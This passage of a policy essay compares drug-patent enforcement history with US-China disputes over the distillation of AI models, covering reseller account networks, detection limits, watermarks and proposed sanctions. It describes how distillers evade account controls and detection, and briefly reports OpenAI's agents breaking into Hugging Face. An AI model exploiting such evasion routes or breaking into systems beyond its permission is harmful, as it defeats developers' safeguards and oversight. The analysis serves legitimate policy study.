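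The United States opened a case against South Korea in 1985, and within about a year South Korea, which depended heavily on American customers, agreed to introduce patents on drug products. Brazil refused, and in 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on some $39 million of its exports. Brazil then promised a new law, which it passed in 1996. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush suspended duty-free treatment for about $60 million of Indian exports, mostly chemicals and medicines, but India did not change its law. China, facing tariffs on a much larger volume of trade, signed an agreement in January 1992 and granted patents on drug products from the start of 1993.

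India accepted drug patents only as part of a larger trade deal. In the negotiations that created the WTO, India and Brazil led the opposition to including intellectual property. They lost, partly because the agreements were a single package, so a country that rejected TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement, would have lost the others too. The package ended US and European quotas on imports of textiles and clothing, one of India's main exports. It also gave India a court-like procedure for trade disputes, which offered some protection from Section 301, and ten years to prepare for drug product patents. India's exemption for drug products and the last textile quotas both ended on 1 January 2005.

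Critics of TRIPS dispute that this was a fair exchange, arguing that poorer countries underestimated the agreement's cost and signed under threat. But India did get something for signing, and the WTO could hold it to its promise. While the exemption lasted, India had to accept drug patent applications and keep them in a "mailbox" for later examination. Parliament failed to pass the necessary law, the United States brought a case, and India lost on appeal in December 1997. It amended its patent law in 1999.

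The protection from Section 301 did not last. In 2018 the United States used it to impose tariffs on China over technology transfer and intellectual property. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in 2020, but by then they had helped to produce the "Phase One" trade agreement of January 2020. China promised longer patent terms to make up for approval delays and a procedure for settling patent disputes before a generic goes on sale, and the United States reduced some of the tariffs. China changed its patent law accordingly, the second time it had strengthened drug patents under American trade pressure.

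### South Africa and Novartis

Drug companies also tried to enforce their rights directly against a government. In 1997 South Africa passed a law allowing its health minister to obtain cheaper medicines, including by parallel import (buying the genuine product in another country where it costs less). The local industry association and about forty companies sued in February 1998, arguing that the law gave the minister arbitrary power over their property and breached TRIPS. The American government at first took their side, putting South Africa on its Special 301 watch list and withholding some tariff preferences.

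More than four million South Africans had HIV, and few could afford the patented treatment. In 1999 activists began disrupting Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, and the US government backed down within months. When the case came to court in March 2001, the judge admitted evidence from the Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' group. A few weeks earlier the Indian company Cipla had offered a combination of AIDS drugs for $350 a year per patient, compared with more than $10,000 for the originals in rich countries. The companies withdrew the suit on 19 April 2001. That November the WTO's members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, which helped governments defend later measures such as Thailand's licences to copy patented drugs.

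The companies gave up because winning would have looked monstrous, not because they had lost on the law. American AI laboratories run less risk of this because people are not dying for lack of distilled models. The nearest equivalent to the patients is the large number of businesses, many of them American, that have built products on cheap Chinese open-weight models.

India limited its obligation under TRIPS when it began granting product patents in 2005. Parliament added section 3(d), under which a new form of a known substance is not patentable unless it works significantly better. In 2006 the patent office rejected an application by Novartis, a Swiss company, to patent a crystalline form of imatinib, its leukaemia drug Glivec. Novartis then challenged section 3(d) itself, and the Madras High Court ruled that an alleged breach of TRIPS was a matter for the WTO.

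In *Novartis v. Union of India* (2013), India's Supreme Court upheld the refusal to patent a new form of Glivec. Novartis had shown that the body absorbed about 30% more of the new form, but the court read "efficacy" in section 3(d) to mean therapeutic effect, which better absorption alone did not prove. According to press reports, Glivec cost about $2,600 a month and Indian copies about $175. Successive American administrations have criticised section 3(d) in the Special 301 reports, but no government has challenged it at the WTO.

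If China promised to stop the "theft" of AI models, it would have similar room for interpretation, because Chinese courts would decide what counted as theft. In 2025, a Beijing court protected Douyin's model against a company that had used the model's structure and parameters. A Chinese law along the same lines would cover stolen weights but not training on a model's answers, and China could truthfully report that it was enforcing the law.

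### What enforcement changed in India

Two economic studies give very different impressions of what drug patents cost India. In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006) tried to predict the effects of the reform. They used retail sales data from 1999 and 2000 on the quinolones, a group of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin, to estimate how Indian buyers switched between products as prices changed. They then simulated a market without the domestic versions, as if foreign companies had held enforceable patents.

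India would have lost about $305 million a year, roughly half of its 2000 sales of all systemic antibacterials, the much larger class of drugs that includes quinolones. Indian manufacturers would have lost about $50 million of that in profit, and patients would have borne almost all the rest. The foreign companies would have gained only about $20 million a year. Buyers often treated two Indian brands of different drugs as closer substitutes than an Indian and a foreign brand of the same drug, probably because pharmacies stocked the Indian brands more widely. Removing the Indian brands would therefore have hurt buyers even where a foreign version remained on sale.

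Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, measured the effects of drug patents after 2005. Because the patent office decided on different drugs at different times, they could compare how a drug's price changed after it was patented with how prices changed for drugs not yet patented. A patent raised the price by only 3–6% on average. The increase was larger for newer drugs and for those with a single producer when the new system began. The quantity sold and the number of companies in the market hardly changed.

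The two results are compatible because the first study simulated a market in which every copy disappears, and the 2005 law did not have that effect. Indian companies already making a drug from the mailbox could generally continue if they paid a reasonable royalty. Section 3(d) blocked some patents, and the threat of price controls or compulsory licences probably restrained the owners of others. The second study is therefore better evidence about the law India passed, while the first is a better guide to what strict enforcement would have cost. Duggan and colleagues found a larger effect for newer drugs, which suggests that the cost grows as the drugs that Indian companies were already copying become a smaller part of the market.

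Strict enforcement would have cost India about $305 million and earned the foreign companies about $20 million, so India had no reason to do it without something in return. This comparison is the more useful one for getting China to enforce a rule against distillation, though the ratio may be different for AI. Foreign drug companies sold little in India, whereas Chinese models compete with American ones worldwide, so American laboratories would have more to gain than the drug companies did. China would probably also have more to lose than India did, because it regards AI as a strategic industry.

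### What Washington has done about distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy released NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's central charge, that entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing what it knows with American companies, helping them coordinate and developing best practices for defence. It promises only to "explore a range of measures" for punishment. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

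H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the day before the memorandum came out, would attach consequences to such accusations. As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign entities that have carried out extraction attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts for them. The department would publish the attackers' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on a government website for up to five years.

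Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, an interagency committee would also have to vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The vote would also cover affiliates at least half owned by offenders. Separately, the President could block any of their property that is in the United States or held by Americans.

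The Entity List clause seems to cover only attacks that happen after officials complete their first assessment. If they took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover about a month of conduct, and the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would not count unless they continued. The power to block property has no such limit, but the bill leaves its use entirely to the President.

The administration can use the Entity List without the bill, and Hansen urged the government to do so in November. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The administration had still listed nobody over distillation by 15 October, according to *Washington Is Not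 Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

US officials' language grew harsher in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine foreign open-weight models for signs of theft and could impose sanctions, according to a Ukrainian news report, *США погрожують санкціями проти китайських ШІ моделей через крадіжку інтелектуальної власності* (Сизов, 2026). Within a day or so of Bessent's remarks, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

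The United States also raised the matter in person that month, in the Chengdu meetings that Reuters reported. This was the closest it has come to asking China to enforce something, but the regulators were open to acting only against actual theft. Ministers from the Asia-Pacific economies were meeting in the same city. Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) describes their agreed priorities as computing infrastructure, industrial modernisation and digital tools for small businesses, and does not mention distillation.

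On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The claim about the government matters diplomatically because it implicates Beijing in the conduct Washington wants it to stop. The advisory also discusses at length how far Chinese models depend on distillation, but its recommendations are all for American developers. It advises them to detect distillation better, alter their responses to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

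The United States imposed sanctions over AI secrets in October, but for ordinary theft. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had taken thousands of pages of confidential documents, including some on the design of Google's AI chips. Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, says that the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities that had supported it financially. One of the four is a Beijing venture capital fund, according to the official listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). The sanctions block the fund's property and prohibit almost all transactions with it.

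The government acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which targets significant theft of trade secrets. That law would be difficult to use against a distiller because a model's answers to its customers, unlike Ding's documents, are probably not secret. H.R. 8283 would remove that difficulty, since it requires only a breach of access rules or terms of use.

By early December 2026, the American government had repeatedly accused named Chinese developers of distillation, but there was no public sign that it had penalised any of them for it.

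### China's answer

Chinese officials have avoided arguing about distillation in public, and the Commerce Ministry's main statement does not use the word. On 21 October a spokesperson responded to two American measures, the Ding sanctions and an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), which carries the report by the state news agency Xinhua, dismisses the phrase "theft of trade secrets" as "so-called". The spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching national security, credited the rise of Chinese AI companies to basic research and sustained investment, and said China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its companies.

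The same statement urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, which China has consistently supported. In July, two days after the accusation against Moonshot, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was willing to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). After talks in New York in September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

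In the 1980s, Indian negotiators said openly that a poor country was entitled to copy medicines. The dispute was therefore about what the rule should be, and negotiators can trade concessions over a rule. China denies that its companies have done anything that needs a rule, so it is harder for China to offer to restrain them as a concession.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also complains about American conditions on chip sales to China, including a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing. That requirement has increased Chinese fears of tampering. The commentary argues that American officials blamed reluctant Chinese buyers for delays that American licensing conditions helped cause.

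### What India got and what China is offered

In exchange for drug patents, India got the end of textile quotas, a disputes procedure and a ten-year delay. China has received no comparable offer for restricting distillation, at least in public. Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Both measures benefit the United States as much as China, and Bessent did not make either conditional on China restricting distillation.

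The United States could bargain with tariffs or chips, but China can withhold things the United States wants. According to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), a truce capping American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20% was due to expire on 10 November, and the United States also wanted a steady supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. India had little means of retaliating in 1992 when it lost trade preferences on $60 million of exports. The decision to hold off on DeepSeek in June suggests that the American government thinks China could retaliate fairly effectively.

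China did strengthen drug patents twice, in 1992 and 2020, which is still encouraging for Washington. Both times it faced tariffs across many industries and accepted harm to one of them to limit the damage to the others. A similar trade over distillation is conceivable. But with drug patents, China had something definite to concede, and outsiders can check the result by looking at what pharmacies sell and what courts decide. Training happens on private computers, so the United States would have little way to tell whether China was enforcing a ban on distillation.

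China could make a narrower promise that would be easier to check, which is to act against businesses that create fraudulent accounts with American laboratories. The laboratories can see these accounts on their own systems, even if they can't see what happens to the answers afterwards, so they would notice if the numbers fell. This would fit the distinction that the regulators drew at Chengdu, since using false identities is much closer to ordinary fraud than training a model is. Chinese developers would remain free to learn from answers they obtained honestly. The laboratories would dislike that, but they have a weaker argument against it than against fraud.

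### Whether sanctions would help

The article in Just Security makes the best case for sanctions. Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distillation and lose almost nothing by it, and American companies can't change that by defending themselves, but a government can. The article recommends starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions if the campaigns continue. It also defends the bill's use of "may" rather than "must", because a President could then offer to postpone a penalty in return for better behaviour. And it supports the compulsory assessments, since most of what the public knows about distillation comes from the companies that complain about it.

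The drug record supports part of this. Section 301 worked best as a threat, and a threat is useful only if someone has the discretion to withdraw it. But Section 301 targeted governments, which could change the law for every company in their country, while H.R. 8283 targets individual companies. DeepSeek cannot pass a Chinese law against distillation, and if it stopped distilling, its competitors would still have reason to continue.

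Open weights make enforcement harder. The article cites research on how abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases, which sanctions on named entities cannot easily reach. India's generic drug makers had to build their own factories, but AI developers can download an open-weight model, and sanctions on Moonshot would do nothing about the copies they already have.

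Entity List designations and blocking sanctions would also burden Americans. Just Security's article concedes that a designation would require American cloud providers to screen their customers more carefully, and that blocking sanctions could raise hard legal questions for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It proposes exemptions and wind-down periods, which seems sensible, but each exemption reduces the pressure on the target.

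The public list could be unfair to the companies named on it. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report on objections to the bill, notes that officials might rely on the AI companies' own disclosures without independent evidence, and describes a proposal that Congress require a public summary of the evidence against each company. The bill, however, prohibits the State Department from publishing a laboratory's confidential information on the list without permission. A foreign company could therefore be blacklisted on a competitor's word without being able to see the evidence, which Beijing would exploit.

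A more basic objection is that the complaint about distillation may not deserve its place on the agenda. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) points out that no Chinese model or engineer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This is a fair point about priorities, but it does not show that distillation is harmless.

Sanctions might still be useful as a threat if the President were willing to impose them and Beijing believed it, but the decision in June makes that hard to believe. The only reported delay to a Chinese model from action against distillation involved no help from Beijing. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with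 the matter, who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said that new American limits on overseas computing power could push the release into 2027. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but the safeguards belong to American companies, which can strengthen them without asking any government to enforce anything.

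## Parallel imports and resold access to models

Safeguards that limit who can use an American model, and what a customer can take away from it, reportedly delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Drug companies have tried for decades to control where their products go. Besides fighting copies, they try to stop their own tablets from moving from countries where they charge little to countries where they charge a lot.

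### Genuine goods, counterfeits and copies

A parallel import is a genuine product that somebody buys legally in one country and resells in another without the patent owner's consent. The WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) gives the example of a company that holds patents on a drug in two imaginary countries, Belladonna and Calamine, and charges less in Calamine. If a trader buys packs in Calamine and resells them in Belladonna for less than the company charges there, those packs are parallel imports. The company made the packs and received its Calamine price for them, so it can object only to their resale in Belladonna.

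Under TRIPS, counterfeit goods are those that bear, without permission, a trademark identical to a registered one or practically indistinguishable from it. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2018), WTO official Kampf distinguished counterfeiting from ordinary trademark infringement by the deliberate effort to pass the product off as genuine. An unlicensed generic is a separate case, because its maker sells it openly under its own name. It may infringe a patent in one country and be lawful in another.

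| | Who made it | What the owner objects to | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel import | The owner or its licensee | The country of sale | Real access to a model, resold to someone the laboratory does not serve |
| Counterfeit | Someone else, under the owner's name | The false name | A cheap model that a reseller passes off as a famous one |
| Unlicensed generic | Someone else, under its own name | The copying | A student model |

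A reseller of model access can take part in more than one of these trades at once, because some of its customers only want to use the model while others want to train a student model on its answers.

### Who may stop the resale

Whether a patent owner can block a parallel import depends on the importing country's rule on exhaustion. Under national exhaustion, only a sale inside the country ends the owner's control, so the owner can keep out drugs it sold abroad. Under international exhaustion, a sale anywhere ends that control. The negotiators of TRIPS could not agree on a rule, so Article 6 bars members from using the agreement to challenge each other's choice in a WTO dispute, unless the rule discriminates by nationality. The Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed that each member may set its own regime "without challenge".

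In the EU, exhaustion applies across the whole territory, but only to goods first sold there with the patent owner's consent. *Parallel Imports and the Pricing of Pharmaceutical Products* (Ganslandt and Maskus, 2004) summarises the case law. In *Merck v Stephar*, the European Court of Justice held that a company selling a drug in two member states could not block trade between them, even though the two protected its patent differently. A company can generally still keep out goods that it first sold outside the common market. It can also block packs that a rival made under a compulsory licence, as the court decided in *Pharmon v Hoechst*, because the owner had not chosen to sell them.

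American patent law now restricts importers less than it did, but drug law can still stop them from bringing in medicines. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court held that a patent owner's sale of an item anywhere in the world ends its American patent rights in that item. Under a 1987 statute, only the manufacturer may bring an American-made prescription drug back into the country, and packs made for foreign markets usually lack FDA approval. Congress voted in 2000 to let pharmacists and wholesalers import cheaper drugs, but the Clinton administration declined to implement the measure, saying it could not guarantee the drugs' safety.

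### How much resale lowers prices

Companies charge different prices because incomes differ between countries and because some governments cap drug prices. A trader can profit whenever the gap exceeds the cost of transport, relabelling and permits. Ganslandt and Maskus model what the manufacturer does in response. Suppose buyers in the expensive country want *a − bp* packs at price *p*, and traders bring in *X* packs. The manufacturer has *a − bp − X* customers left, and the price that maximises its profit is

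p = (a − X) / 2b

With *a* = 100 and *b* = 1, the manufacturer charges 50 when there are no imports. If traders bring in 20 packs, it charges 40. The price falls further as more packs arrive, down to the foreign price plus the cost of moving them. If the supply of cheap packs were unlimited, the manufacturer would have to set that price at once and the traders would sell nothing. In practice, manufacturers limit the supply by rationing their foreign wholesalers, so they tolerate some resale and keep most of the price difference.

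Sweden offered a good test because it banned parallel imports of medicines until it joined the EU on 1 January 1995. Ganslandt and Maskus followed the country's 50 best-selling active substances from 1994 to 1999. By 1998 parallel imports had 6% of the whole market and 16% of sales of those 50 substances, although Swedish prices were about 21% above those in Italy and Spain. Most products had no parallel imports, but for one product they had taken 72% of sales.

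Ganslandt and Maskus estimated that parallel imports cut manufacturers' prices by 12–19%. They tried to correct for the fact that traders choose products whose prices are high, which hides some of the effect in a raw comparison. In that comparison, manufacturers raised their prices between 1994 and 1998 by 6.4% on products that faced parallel imports and by 7.6% on the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

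Granlund (2022), in *Direct and indirect savings from parallel imports in Sweden*, doubts the correction, which relied partly on exchange rates. Exchange rates may affect a company's Swedish prices even without resale, for example because other countries use Swedish prices to set their own. Using a different method on data from 2002 to 2007, Granlund found that parallel imports lowered the prices of competing packs by about 6% in the long run. The imports were about 9% cheaper than local packs, and altogether they reduced the cost of patented drugs by 4%. Sweden then let sellers give pharmacies discounts. In data from 2011 to 2017, imported and local packs had almost the same list prices, and competition no longer had a measurable effect on those prices. Granlund concludes that pharmacies were getting the savings through secret discounts instead.

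The smaller estimate is probably more accurate, and even a 4% saving on a national drug bill is worthwhile. But resale did not make drug prices converge across Europe. *Strategic Responses to Parallel Trade* (Kyle, 2011) offers part of the explanation, using drug prices and sales in 30 countries from 1993 to 2004. EU competition law limits how far companies can ration supply, and governments regulate their prices, so companies changed their products instead. Kyle's data are consistent with companies selling different versions in different countries, dropping some versions altogether, and choosing packaging that made resale more expensive. An AI laboratory could similarly show customers summaries instead of reasoning traces, or not launch in some regions. Such measures make resale less attractive, but they also give honest customers a worse product.

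### Discounted HIV drugs return to Europe

Resale is more troubling when the seller lowered the price for people who could not pay more. In the early 2000s GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold HIV drugs to Senegal, Ivory Coast, the Republic of Congo, Togo and Guinea-Bissau for 10–20% of their European prices. McKerrow's *Profiteers undermine preferential pricing and make millions diverting cheap drugs* describes how 28 shipments were on their way to Antwerp, and then to European pharmacies, within three weeks of reaching African airports. GSK said that some had never left the airports. It had charged about $3 million for the drugs, which were worth about $18 million in Europe.

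Spooner reported in a Canadian medical journal in November 2002 that Belgian customs officers had become suspicious of a shipment from Senegal to a Dutch wholesaler. Somebody had relabelled the French packs in Dutch. According to the Washington Post's *HIV Drugs for Africa Diverted to Europe* (2002), GSK said that nearly a quarter of the Combivir intended for Africa had not reached patients over the previous year.

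European law favoured GSK, since the company had sold these drugs for use outside the EU and had not consented to their sale inside it. But customs officers had no way to recognise the packs. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 953/2003* (2003) addressed this the following May by letting companies register discounted medicines for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria if they made the packs look different from the European versions. Customs could then stop registered products at the border, and national authorities could send seized drugs to poor countries or destroy them. By 2005 GSK had dyed the African tablets red and added new bar codes, according to FDAnews' *GlaxoSmithKline Reformats Antiretrovirals to Curb Copying* (2005).

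The regulation's effect is hard to judge. The European Commission's *Annual Report (2012-2013)* (2014) records no attempt to re-import registered products illegally in those two years, but by then very few were being sold under the scheme. Only GSK had ever registered any products, nine in total. Sales under the scheme fell from 2.1 million packs in 2006 to 4,765 in 2012, mainly because African buyers had switched to generic makers, some of them licensed by GSK.

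McKerrow also questioned GSK's statement that Africans were the main losers, since every pack sold in Europe at full price displaced one of GSK's own. Both complaints seem fair, because patients in five poor countries went without medicine and GSK lost perhaps $15 million in profit.

### Indian generics in Dutch airports

The Dutch authorities caused more trouble when they stopped goods that were lawful both where they came from and where they were going. A 2003 EU regulation let patent owners ask customs to detain suspect goods, including goods in transit. In 2008 Dutch customs stopped 17 shipments of medicines, 16 of them from India. That December, officers held about 570 kg of losartan, a blood-pressure drug that the Indian company Dr. Reddy's had sold to a buyer in Brazil. Losartan was patented in the Netherlands but not in India or Brazil. The shipment went back to India after about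 five weeks. Another seizure, which became public in March 2009, involved an HIV drug bound for Nigeria and paid for by Unitaid, an international health fund.

The legal basis for the seizures was a fiction, accepted by Dutch courts, that let customs treat goods in transit as if they had been made in the Netherlands. India and Brazil each opened a WTO case in May 2010, arguing that the seizures violated the right of free transit under the WTO's trade rules and that a national patent gave its owner no control over goods not meant for sale in that country. They also warned that the practice threatened the supply of medicines to poor countries.

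India and the EU reached an understanding in July 2011. That December the European Court of Justice ruled that customs could not treat goods in transit as fakes without evidence that somebody meant to sell them in the EU. A new customs regulation in 2013 took the same approach to medicines. Neither WTO case reached a panel. Stopping the trade in transit was convenient for patent owners, but they had no right to do it.

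Washington could make the same mistake by pressing a third country to act against a Chinese student model hosted there. If neither the developer's country nor the customer's forbids distillation, that third country would in effect be enforcing an American company's terms of use. Officials had also called lawful generics "counterfeits", which made the seizures sound like consumer protection. In 2017 the World Health Organization's members adopted the phrase "substandard and falsified" partly to keep patent disputes out of the discussion of dangerous medicines. Like "counterfeit", the term "distillation attack" blurs a distinction, because it covers both breach of contract and organised fraud.

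### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. Resellers meet the demand by obtaining many accounts and selling access to them. For a programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with code, buying this access is much like buying a parallel import, since the answers are genuine and someone has usually paid Anthropic for them.

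Exhaustion would not help the reseller, though. It ends an owner's control over an item the owner has sold, but a laboratory sells a service that it performs on its own computers each time a customer sends a prompt. EU copyright law expressly excludes online services from exhaustion. *Parallel Trade and Exhaustion of Intellectual Property in WTO Law Revisited* finds the limits of the principle unclear in digital trade, but the difficult cases concern downloads, which leave the buyer with a copy. An account opened under a false name also lacks the laboratory's consent. The HIV drugs are a better comparison here, because the traders got them by misrepresenting where the drugs were going.

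In its disclosure of 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies it accused, with very different totals for each.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | Evidence linking the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
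| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, which it based partly on network addresses and on reports from unnamed industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

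Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic did not publish its logs, and the one prompt it printed only approximated those it had seen. Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* typically repeated the figures without testing them. Other companies made similar claims at about the same time. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to get around its restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract abilities from Gemini. American agencies accused the same three companies and three others in their September advisory, though they may have relied partly on what the laboratories told them.

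All the companies making these reports compete with the accused, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. But Anthropic also named the companies it accused and described specific evidence that a court could one day examine, so inventing the story would have been reckless. It is reasonable to believe that the accounts existed and that the three companies used them. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that it is hard to measure from outside what the answers contributed to any particular Chinese model.

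### Six hundred and seventy exchanges per account

On volume alone, the average account would have looked like a fairly light customer's. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be seven or eight a day. A programmer using a coding agent can exceed that in a morning, because the agent may send a separate request for each file it reads and each test it runs.

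Use per account varied widely around this average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means about 3,400 to 34,000 exchanges per account. If Moonshot had fewer than 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts, the others averaged roughly 550 to 570 exchanges each. A limit on each customer's use might therefore have caught Moonshot and missed most of the rest.

Examining customers one at a time works badly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory has ten million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and a test that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags only 1% of honest customers. (All these figures except the 24,000 are invented.) The test would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so more than four out of five flagged customers would be innocent. A stricter test would flag fewer honest customers but miss more distillers.

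The evidence is much clearer when a laboratory looks across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking request for data analysis that becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One of the reseller networks it found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and carried requests from both ordinary customers and distillers. To find such a network, a laboratory has to compare customers, and ideally share information with other laboratories and cloud companies. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with both.

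Small campaigns would be harder to find even this way. The Shanghai researchers who improved Alibaba's Qwen model started with about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. At 670 exchanges per account, collecting that many would take eight accounts. Account controls can make it harder to collect millions of answers, but they are unlikely to stop someone who needs only a few thousand good ones.

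### Checking customers and tracking packs

Putting a unique number on each pack of medicine is the pharmaceutical equivalent of keeping better account records. In 2002 GSK's batch numbers showed where the diverted drugs should have gone, but only after Belgian customs had noticed something odd. Since February 2019 most prescription packs in the EU have carried a unique code, which the pharmacist scans before handing over the medicine. The system raises an alarm if the code is unknown or another pharmacy has already used it. The United States has been introducing its own system to trace individual packs under a 2013 law.

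A pack code lets a pharmacist check the medicine itself, whereas a customer identity check, like the one a bank makes before opening an account, establishes who opened the account. A customer who gives a true identity can still resell access, just as GSK's drugs were resold even though it knew the names of its African buyers. The check is still useful because it makes a banned customer harder to replace. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, which is possible only if accounts are cheap to open. If each account required a real person or company that could be barred for good, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost far more to run.

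GSK lost control of its tablets once they left the warehouse, but a model stays on the laboratory's computers, and customers must return to it for each new answer. The laboratory can therefore monitor each account and close it at any time, though it can't track an answer after sending it. The closest thing to a pack code on the answer itself would be a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that the government was finding American models' watermarks in many Chinese ones. Even if he is right, a watermark can only help to show where a student model learned something, since there is no equivalent of a pharmacist to keep that model from its users.

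Identity checks also burden legitimate users. Anthropic says that distillers most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. Such schemes often include free or discounted use, so, like GSK's African discounts, they can become a source of cheap supply for people outside the intended group. European drug companies warned in 2002 that diversion might lead companies to leave the discount programme. If AI laboratories also withdraw their discounts, the effort to stop Moonshot will harm students and independent safety researchers.

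Acting against the resellers would spare more of those people. Just Security suggests financial sanctions on the operators of the account networks, and H.R. 8283 also has a category for these operators. Resellers are a better target than ordinary customers, though sanctions would do less to an operator with no property or customers in the United States. The 2002 traders were easier to reach because their wholesalers were in the Netherlands.

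### After the answers leave

Each pill can be taken only once, so the 28 shipments of HIV drugs could treat only a limited number of people. The diversion was over once customs had stopped the trade and the last pack was gone. By contrast, a distiller who has paid for an answer can train on it any number of times and copy it to another laboratory for free. Fedasiuk points out that anyone with a model's answers, including a legitimate customer, can rearrange them into training data. Closing the account stops new answers but doesn't prevent the customer from training on those they already have.

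In Ganslandt and Maskus's model, manufacturers can keep Swedish prices well above Spanish ones because traders can get only a limited number of Spanish packs. The supply of a student model has no such limit once its developer publishes the weights. Any hosting company can then offer the student, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. A customer who finds the student good enough has little reason to pay more for the teacher, though the effect is weaker if the student is noticeably worse.

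The supply of answers still matters before publication because old answers lose value when a better teacher comes out and because some uses require live access to the teacher. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Stored transcripts cannot grade a student's new attempts, although a developer with enough stored grades could train its own grader. For a laboratory trying to protect its revenue, closing accounts is most useful in the weeks after a new model appears, when few competitors have any of its answers.

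Once a developer has published a student's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can use it as a teacher. Somebody who distils Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs no account with Anthropic, so they would avoid Anthropic's identity checks however much K3 had learned from Fable. Anthropic warns that abilities released in this way spread beyond any single government's control. If the worry is that one of those abilities could help somebody make a weapon, controls fail if even one developer gets around them and publishes a student with that ability.

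## Compulsory licensing

Patent owners rely on governments to keep copies off the market, but a government can also let copies in by granting a compulsory licence, which doesn't need the owner's consent. The owner keeps the patent and can still enforce it against anyone without a licence. Poorer countries have used these licences mainly to buy cheaper HIV drugs. China has not licensed anybody to copy American AI models, but its refusal to treat distillation as theft might have much the same effect.

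### What Article 31 allows

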